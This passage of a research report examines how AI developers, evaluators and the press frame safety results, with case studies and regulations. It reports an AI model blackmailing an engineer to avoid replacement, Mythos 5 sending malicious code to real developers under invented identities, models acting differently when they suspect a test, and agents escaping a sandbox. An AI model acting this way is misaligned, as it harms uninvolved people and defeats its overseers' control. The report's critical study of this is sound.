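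No report satisfied the remaining seven questions. None included an example test question or fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities. None specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. This last omission helps spin the most, because it lets a developer reconcile almost any score with its preferred verdict.

The sample was small, and it probably made companies' reporting look better than it is, because the researchers chose companies that already published a lot. The reports also came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have written them to meet it. Reed and colleagues left out trials with human participants and attempts by experts to provoke dangerous answers, which developers often rely on in close decisions.

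The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covered more companies in less depth. In November 2025 it recorded what eight developers had disclosed about their tests in four areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported evaluations in all four. xAI had reported them in three and Meta in two, although Meta's statement on biological and chemical risks didn't describe its methods. The institute found no such evaluations from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These findings don't cover the newer models that all eight have released since.

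Coding spin requires finer judgements than counting what is present or absent in a report, and even that count can go wrong. The institute credits Google with human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests on biological, chemical and related weapons, whereas Reed and colleagues found no comparison with human experts in that model's report. The two groups may have used different documents or meant different things by "baseline".

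In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results, many of which looked strong, showed that their models were safe. He also argued that the companies underestimated their models' abilities by testing them poorly. If he is right, the problem is in the full reports as well as the summaries, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

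According to the Future of Life Institute, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even though the model scored at or above the level of human experts, within the margin of error, on all six tests. The verdict and the scores can both be true, because multiple-choice tests measure knowledge and building a weapon requires much more. But Google needed to explain that difference for the scores to support the verdict.

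There are objections to Stein-Perlman's argument. A developer might reasonably withhold details of a weapons test because they could help an attacker, and STREAM allows this if an outside party vouches for the missing information. His argument is also one critic's reading, without a coding scheme or a second reader. Reed and colleagues, who studied reports from the same few months, were less critical. They found useful details in every report and thought many gaps would be easy to fill. But they also found that no report specified what would prove its conclusions wrong, which supports the core of his complaint.

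### How common is spin itself?

Nobody appears to have published a count of spin in AI safety summaries like those in medicine, with a defined sample, written rules and two independent coders. So there is no percentage to compare with the 58% of abstract conclusions that had spin in the first medical count. Published criticism can't provide one, because critics quote the worst lines they find and rarely record how many fair ones they read first.

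A simple count of good and bad news would not be enough, as a rough tally of OpenAI's two latest overviews shows. In the September overview for GPT-6 Astra, one of the seven points mainly reports that something got worse (the model became harder to monitor). In the November overview for GPT-6.2, four of the seven do (the omitted obstacles, weaker resistance to jailbreaks, greater awareness of tests and a better ability to evade monitoring). OpenAI may have become franker in those two months, or the newer models may have had more regressions to report. Only a comparison with the full results in both cards could distinguish between these explanations.

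Wordings that can mislead appear in recent documents from the three developers that disclose the most, often near plain admissions of bad news. A company's reputation for openness is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular sentence is misleading. Nobody knows how often such a sentence would change a reader's view of the model, and outsiders can't find out for developers that publish no results.

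## How do announcements and news reports describe the same results?

No one appears to have measured how often the description of AI safety results changes between a system card and a company announcement or news story. Health researchers have measured this for medical findings, which newspapers often take from university press releases.

### Press releases and health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories about the same research. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, causal claims stronger than the article's, and conclusions about humans from animal research that went beyond the article's.

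| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had already done so. This suggests that much of the exaggeration starts in press offices rather than newsrooms. An observational study can't prove this, though, because press officers and reporters may be independently inclined to exaggerate the same findings. The researchers also used the journal article as their standard, so they missed any exaggeration by the scientists in the article itself. They found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

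*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. In 64 releases, the researchers matched the headline and main claims to the evidence, with firm wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlations. In 79, they added a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. They made both changes in 80 and used the other 89 as controls.

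The effect on the news was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had assigned the release to receive matched wording, compared with 52% otherwise. Press offices did not always keep the changes, and some control releases were already cautious. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by the wording actually published, the figures were 60% and 32%. But press officers had influenced that wording, so this larger difference does not come from a randomized comparison. Matched wording did not appear to reduce coverage, as about 55% of releases made the news with or without it.

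Press offices may also respond to criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that exaggerated causal claims became less common after the 2014 study, but notes that natural fluctuation or other changes could explain the drop.

### The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. In the abstract of the system card, Anthropic described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" compared with its previous best model. In the announcement, it described abilities instead, writing that AI models had learned to "spot vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them" and that Mythos Preview showed "a leap in these cyber skills".

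Anthropic's "leap" covered both finding software flaws and exploiting them, which are different skills. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that mishandles memory, while exploiting it means working out the exact input that lets an attacker take control.

Some commentators repeated the strongest claims as fact. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, stated that the model had "autonomously identified and exploited" previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An expert quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* accepted some of the results but doubted this one, saying it was unclear "what role humans played". The expert also suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

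Independent tests did not settle the argument, because people could quote them in support of either side. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Tom Quinn, reporting the same tests for the news site digit.fyi, began by saying that "the jury is still out" on the danger, because the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. He also mentioned the "step up". Both descriptions are accurate, but the inconclusive result gives no reassurance that well-defended systems are safe from the model.

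In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The report combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, and most of them measure the ability to exploit flaws. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Epoch gives the 90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months, only in a note.

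Epoch also explains why some sceptics had seen no jump. Some benchmark results came from an early version of the model, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On other benchmarks, both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was about 3.6 times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, and people who search harder will find more flaws with any good tool. The maintainers of the software curl got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Curl was a hard test because it had been heavily checked, including by other AI tools, and the easier flaws had already been removed. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget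 would separate the effect of the model from that of the funding.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and suggests that its practical advantage in finding flaws may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Anthropic's claim of a "leap" was therefore well supported for exploiting flaws but uncertain for finding them. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to criticism that his explainer video had been too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50". The question is hard to answer as a whole because the evidence for finding flaws differs from the evidence for exploiting them.

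### The blackmail test

In May 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4. In one group of tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another AI system. The testers instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They had designed the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced.

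Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so 84% of the time even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. Testers built the scenario to provoke blackmail, so readers can't infer from the 84% rate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic added that earlier models had also resorted to blackmail, though less often, and that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision makers, when they were available.

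In its summary of the alignment findings, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. "Rare" and "84%" can both be true, because "rare" refers to the model's behavior across many situations and "84%" to its behavior in one. A reader who saw only one of them would be badly misled.

Anthropic's launch post did not mention the blackmail, so journalists took it from the system card. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both headlines present a test result as a general habit, leaving out the fictional company, the planted affair, the instruction to think about long-term goals and the lack of other options. Both articles explained further down that the testers had left the model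 little choice.

Leaving out a condition doesn't always make a result sound worse than it is. The next month, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, most of which blackmailed someone in at least some cases. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, and 7% of the time when it wrote that it was being tested. The model may therefore have behaved better in the fictional setting than it would have if it had always believed the threat. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, so something else could explain the difference.

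A short description can include the main condition. Anthropic (2026) introduces similar simulations from the summer of 2026 by saying that they show what models do when, "under controlled conditions, we actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". Agentic misalignment means harmful behaviour by models that act on their own.

### Two accounts of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In the worst run, an error in the instructions prohibited the intended route. After trying permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that a machine in the exercise would download software from a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

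Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project that belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test. It emailed them while posing as a human and invented another person to vouch for the change. The developers did not accept the code.

UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. UK AISI's is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes Anthropic's findings in detail.

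| | UK AISI's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | The attempted attack on real people | "Some concerning behavior", then the test's open internet access and disabled safeguards |
| What it calls the conduct | A "supply-chain attack", with signs of "motivated reasoning" | "A severe form of dishonesty" |
| Why newer models attack less | Better alignment or greater awareness of being tested | Better training may have contributed |
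| Main caveats | Covers only cybersecurity tests; relies on the models' written reasoning and answers | Replays may differ from the original run; AI models classified the results |

Each organization opens by emphasizing the other's responsibility more than its own. In its first paragraph, Anthropic explains how the institute set up the test before mentioning "unsanctioned actions", and doesn't describe the malicious code or false identities. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the attack in their first paragraph, but their executive summary doesn't mention that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access or that the instructions contained an error.

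Both organizations disclosed their own part. In its August *Incident Report*, UK AISI had admitted that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Anthropic said it had never before seen its models aim this kind of social engineering at real people. It also said in mitigation that the error made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible", and that the safeguards on the public model would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The error only partly excuses the behaviour, because UK AISI found that Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

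Two of the experiments seem to conflict. Anthropic replayed the run many times without real internet access. In replays that started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. The institute edited the model's notes just before the model submitted the malicious code. After 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued in every run. When the institute added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

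The timing of the edits may explain the difference. When Anthropic replayed the run from the middle or end of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of cases, and in only 5% when the record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". Mythos 5 would look responsive to the risk of harm in a news story that gave only the fall from 83% to 13%, but indifferent in one that gave only the institute's 16 edits.

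XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the clearest disagreement is over newer models. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's newer models also showed much more awareness that the exercise might be a test of alignment, so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The institute's caution is better supported than a claim that training solved the problem, but the results don't show that training failed.

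The June system card's executive summary called Mythos 5's behaviour "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8's, whereas the institute found rates of 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. That gap probably exaggerates how much the two models differ in general, because the institute built these scenarios around something Mythos 5 had already done. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room to continue, so longer runs might have raised its rate. The institute's own summary can mislead too, because it says most of the models "sometimes" attempted such attacks, which covers rates of both 60% and 0.3%.

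The institute also became firmer about harm without explaining why. In August, it wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stated that "no real-world harm was caused". The investigation it introduced was about why the model acted as it did, not whether anyone had been harmed. Medical coders count this change from "no evidence of" to "none" as spin, and here a government body made it in describing its own test.

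The two organizations also counted the runs differently. The institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) across seven models, while Anthropic reported them in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's figure is more informative about its model and less flattering to it.

Many journalists focused on the number of actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the models "took 19 actions to try to hack third-parties". The institute had stressed that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* included the institute's caveats beneath its headline, and The Record quoted the institute's request to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

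Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objected that people were grouping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK institute had done so on purpose. In Martin's view, the shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

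### Do developers exaggerate danger or play it down?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their models because a frightening model sounds powerful. Others think companies play down the danger to reassure customers and regulators. Critics can fit almost any statement to one of these suspicions by reading warnings as advertising and reassurances as concealment. Telling which suspicion is right would require comparing companies' claims with independent testers' results. Those results should usually be less worrying than the announcements if companies exaggerate, and more worrying if they play down the danger.

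The cases so far show no consistent pattern. Independent evidence broadly confirmed Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws but did not fully support its claim about finding them. The alignment paragraph of the June executive summary left out the UK institute's sabotage finding, which was more worrying than anything the paragraph included.

The difference may come from how each result affects sales. Security firms will pay for a model that is good at hacking, so a dangerous skill can also be a selling point. Customers don't want a model that blackmails its users or sabotages their research. A company therefore has a commercial reason to emphasize dangerous skills and say little about misbehaviour. Anthropic put hacking at the centre of its April announcement and left blackmail out of its launch post the year before, which fits this explanation. The omission fits poorly with the idea that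 Anthropic used the blackmail result as advertising, since the company had put the result only in the system card and the alarm came from headlines.

A company could also have reason to exaggerate a skill in one document and play it down in another. A high biology score can attract research customers, but it is a disadvantage if it triggers stronger safeguards or delays the release. Comparing how the company describes the same score in both documents would directly test whether it does this.

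Anthropic's harsh language about the July incident is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because the institute had already made the incident public. In a milder description on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet", and that testers had switched off the safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. Those sentences do not mention deception. The change may reflect what Anthropic learned from its investigation rather than outside pressure. Incidents that only the developer knows about are a better test of candour, and Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, five days before the institute published its report.

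A proper study would collect the claims in many launch posts before independent results came out, sort them into skills, misbehaviour and safeguards, and record the direction of any errors. The researchers would need to choose the claims by a fixed rule and cover several developers, since the cases here come mostly from Anthropic. To establish anyone's motive, they would also need drafts and internal messages like the emails about gabapentin.

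## Who controls the wording, and what do the rules require?

AI developers publish policies that assign responsibility for decisions about a model's risks. Outsiders can use these policies to work out who could change a safety report before a director sees it, though developers don't publish drafts of the reports or staff comments on them.

### Who writes the reports and who approves them

A documentation team writes OpenAI's safety reports. David Robinson, who is not a programmer or a data scientist, led it until he resigned in October 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes the team's members as go-betweens who are close enough to the engineers to understand a model and can explain it to everyone else. Writers in this position choose the words for results that other people produced, so some of the framing in a system card may arise before any executive reads the draft.

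OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, describes the next steps. The current version dates from April 2025. Staff send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision.

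OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief this committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Committee members can ask for more than the briefing contains, but they need to know what to ask for. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. He should be well able to question a briefing. The article also says the committee has final approval over safety decisions. That goes further than the framework, under which management decides and the board may overrule management.

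Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold. If they chose to go ahead with a release, they had to send their decision, the full capability report and the feedback on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors. Version 3.0 reorganized the policy around periodic risk reports.

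Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one or more internal councils had to approve the response plan when a model reached a warning level. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was not one of these councils.

All these procedures concern decisions about models and safeguards. They don't assign anyone to check that an executive summary matches the results behind it. The executives who approve a release can also approve the document that justifies it.

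### What Robinson alleged

Robinson announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wrote there that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. Those roles made him well placed to know about pressure on the wording of safety reports.

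David Robinson's main complaint is about how OpenAI operates. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He told NPR in an interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

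Neither Constantin nor Japan Today reports any claim by Robinson that managers softened a result, removed a finding or overruled his team. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI spun its reports. It doesn't show that the reports were free of spin either, since he may have had reasons not to discuss how they were drafted.

Two of Robinson's criticisms still matter to anyone who reads a system card. The first is that the company hurries from one launch to the next, which probably leaves the team less time to compare the summary with the results. He also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests, a problem that even a faithful summary can't correct.

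An OpenAI spokesperson, replying to Bloomberg, did not address how reports are written. According to Constantin, the company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) places Robinson in "a growing chorus" of industry employees raising alarms.

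Some evidence suggests that bad results can override commercial pressure. Constantin reports that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. 新智元 reports that on 10 September, Robinson was advertising for a "safety transparency editor", so OpenAI was apparently willing to pay someone to work on how it explained its safety results.

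### What outside evaluators may publish

Readers can check a developer's account more easily if an outside tester publishes one too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The dispute was about embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within a company and see its confidential systems. The companies feared the evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and banning anyone embedded at one company from working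 at another at the same time.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

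Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, because embedded evaluation has barely begun and many of the firms that do it may count as new. The promise also covered only "key findings", so a company could keep it while removing the details that explain them. OpenAI's position leaves it free to make cuts but lets readers learn that it has done so, which they couldn't tell if the cuts were unmarked.

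The report relies on anonymous sources describing negotiations that were changing within days, so it does not establish what evaluators will ultimately be able to publish. There is also some counterevidence in a contract that Stan mentions and Reuters has seen. It states that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

An earlier investigation shows how much a developer can control when it sets the terms. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions they had agreed on with the company beforehand. They could not query the main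 model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A report written on those terms could omit the most important question even if everything in it were accurate.

The developer usually also pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. Medical audits found no clear link between industry funding and spin, so payment alone is a weak reason to distrust an evaluator, and a developer's right to approve the evaluator's text is a stronger one.

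### Good reasons to edit

Some cuts protect the public, because a description of how a tester got a model to explain a weapon could help someone repeat it, and publishing a jailbreak that hasn't been fixed is dangerous. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many details relevant to safety and security "are legitimately confidential". A company can also fairly keep its training methods from competitors and correct an evaluator who has misunderstood how its systems work.

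The details that companies want to withhold often determine how much a result means. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

Suppose an evaluator writes, "The model answered 40% of our questions about dangerous chemistry. After two days of extra training on laboratory protocols, it answered 75%." The developer removes the second sentence because it reveals a training method and could help an attacker. Both reasons are good, but readers no longer learn that two days of training could take the model from failing most of the questions to answering most of them. The evaluator could keep the warning and leave out the method by writing that "modest further training raised the score to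 75%". Whether the published report includes that sentence depends on who has final approval of the wording.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors and companies publish a summarized or redacted version of the audit report, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Their proposal would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This would serve a board well if its members read the full report. Outsiders would still depend on the shorter version, and Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

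### What the law requires

The main rules do more to require summaries and specify what they must contain than to require that they be faithful to the evidence.

| Rule | Must developers publish a summary? | Does the rule set its content? | Must it be faithful? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | In outline | No specific rule for the public version | European Commission, under the AI Act |
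| California's SB 53 | Yes, with each new frontier model | In outline | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Must publish information on safety protocols | In outline | Penalizes false statements | State attorney general |

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused. For each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public, signatories send a full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It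 must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations, so that officials can interpret the results themselves.

These requirements are demanding. The Code requires something close to a statement of what would prove a developer's conclusions wrong, which no developer had given in the 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues audited. But this requirement applies to the version that goes to the regulator. The public version is a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signatories need to publish even this summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

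Signatories to the Code must also include available reports by independent evaluators, on terms that respect confidentiality and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This requirement supports the evaluators' side in the dispute Reuters described, although it doesn't settle what counts as confidential.

The AI Office receives the full report, so its staff can compare it with the public summary. Their power to act on a mismatch is less clear. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act or for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. To fine a developer for a public summary that merely played down a bad result, the Commission would have to show that the summary breached the Act.

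California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. When developers with annual revenue above $500 million release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's and OpenAI's regressions on conversations about self-harm would not meet that definition.

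A developer can meet the duty with a system card, so the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can legally serve as the summary. The two-page executive summary at the front has no separate legal status, and no provision governs what a company includes in it from the body of the card.

The broader ban on misleading statements covers anything materially false or misleading that a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, so it could apply to a launch post as well as a report. A large developer that violates the ban faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

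The law would probably not have applied to Anthropic's June summary, which called Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and left out the UK institute's sabotage finding. The attorney general would have to prove that the phrase was about catastrophic risk and was materially misleading, even though Anthropic printed the full finding in the same document. Anthropic could reply that the institute was unsure what the result implied for real use. The law is better suited to false claims than to selective emphasis, which makes up most spin.

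Under SB 53, a company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a cut had protected a secret or hidden bad news.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Even the state receives only this summary. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot compare them with anything.

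Large developers must also run an anonymous channel through which staff who work on these risks can report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who believed a summary broke the ban on misleading statements could use this channel. It is unclear whether the law protects employees who only write the company's reports, because it defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

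Mandatory incident reports could also give officials an independent check on a company's account, but the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues write that the breach of Hugging Face's systems did not have to be reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and issue annual reports. The attorney general can sue over missing reports or false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned materially misleading omissions, which are closer to the problem with most summaries than false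 statements are. Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the California and New York laws. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes as a federal version of those laws, with public safety frameworks, reports on models and rules for redactions. The bill would mainly govern whether reports exist and what they cover. Its prospects are poor while President Trump remains, in Japan Today's words, "vehemently against government regulation of AI".

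### Changes that companies don't announce

When a company revises its safety framework, it usually publishes a short summary of the changes, which readers can check against the old and new texts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) did this for the frameworks of major developers. It covers policies rather than test results, but it comes closer than any other published count to measuring how faithfully AI companies summarize their own safety documents.

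Zhu, a researcher at Oxford, collected every version he could find of 12 developers' published frameworks, and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the developers. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Replacing "we will test" with "we may test" would be material, for example. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

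Some accounts named a general class of commitment but not the particular change, so Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (unmentioned changes + partly mentioned changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = unmentioned changes / all material changes

Companies made 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account. The strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate was 30% (26% to 35%).

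| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

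The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

Companies were more open about changes that made them look stricter. On the strict measure, readers could not identify 70% of the changes that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level partly by AI progress at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its levels. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and it did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

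Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 for the difference between weakened and strengthened commitments. That test treats the changes as independent, but many come from the same document. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and notes that the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

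The coding also has weaknesses. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50, and their agreement with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change was only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial. The lenient rate is therefore more dependable than the strict one, and even by that measure, companies said nothing about three in ten changes.

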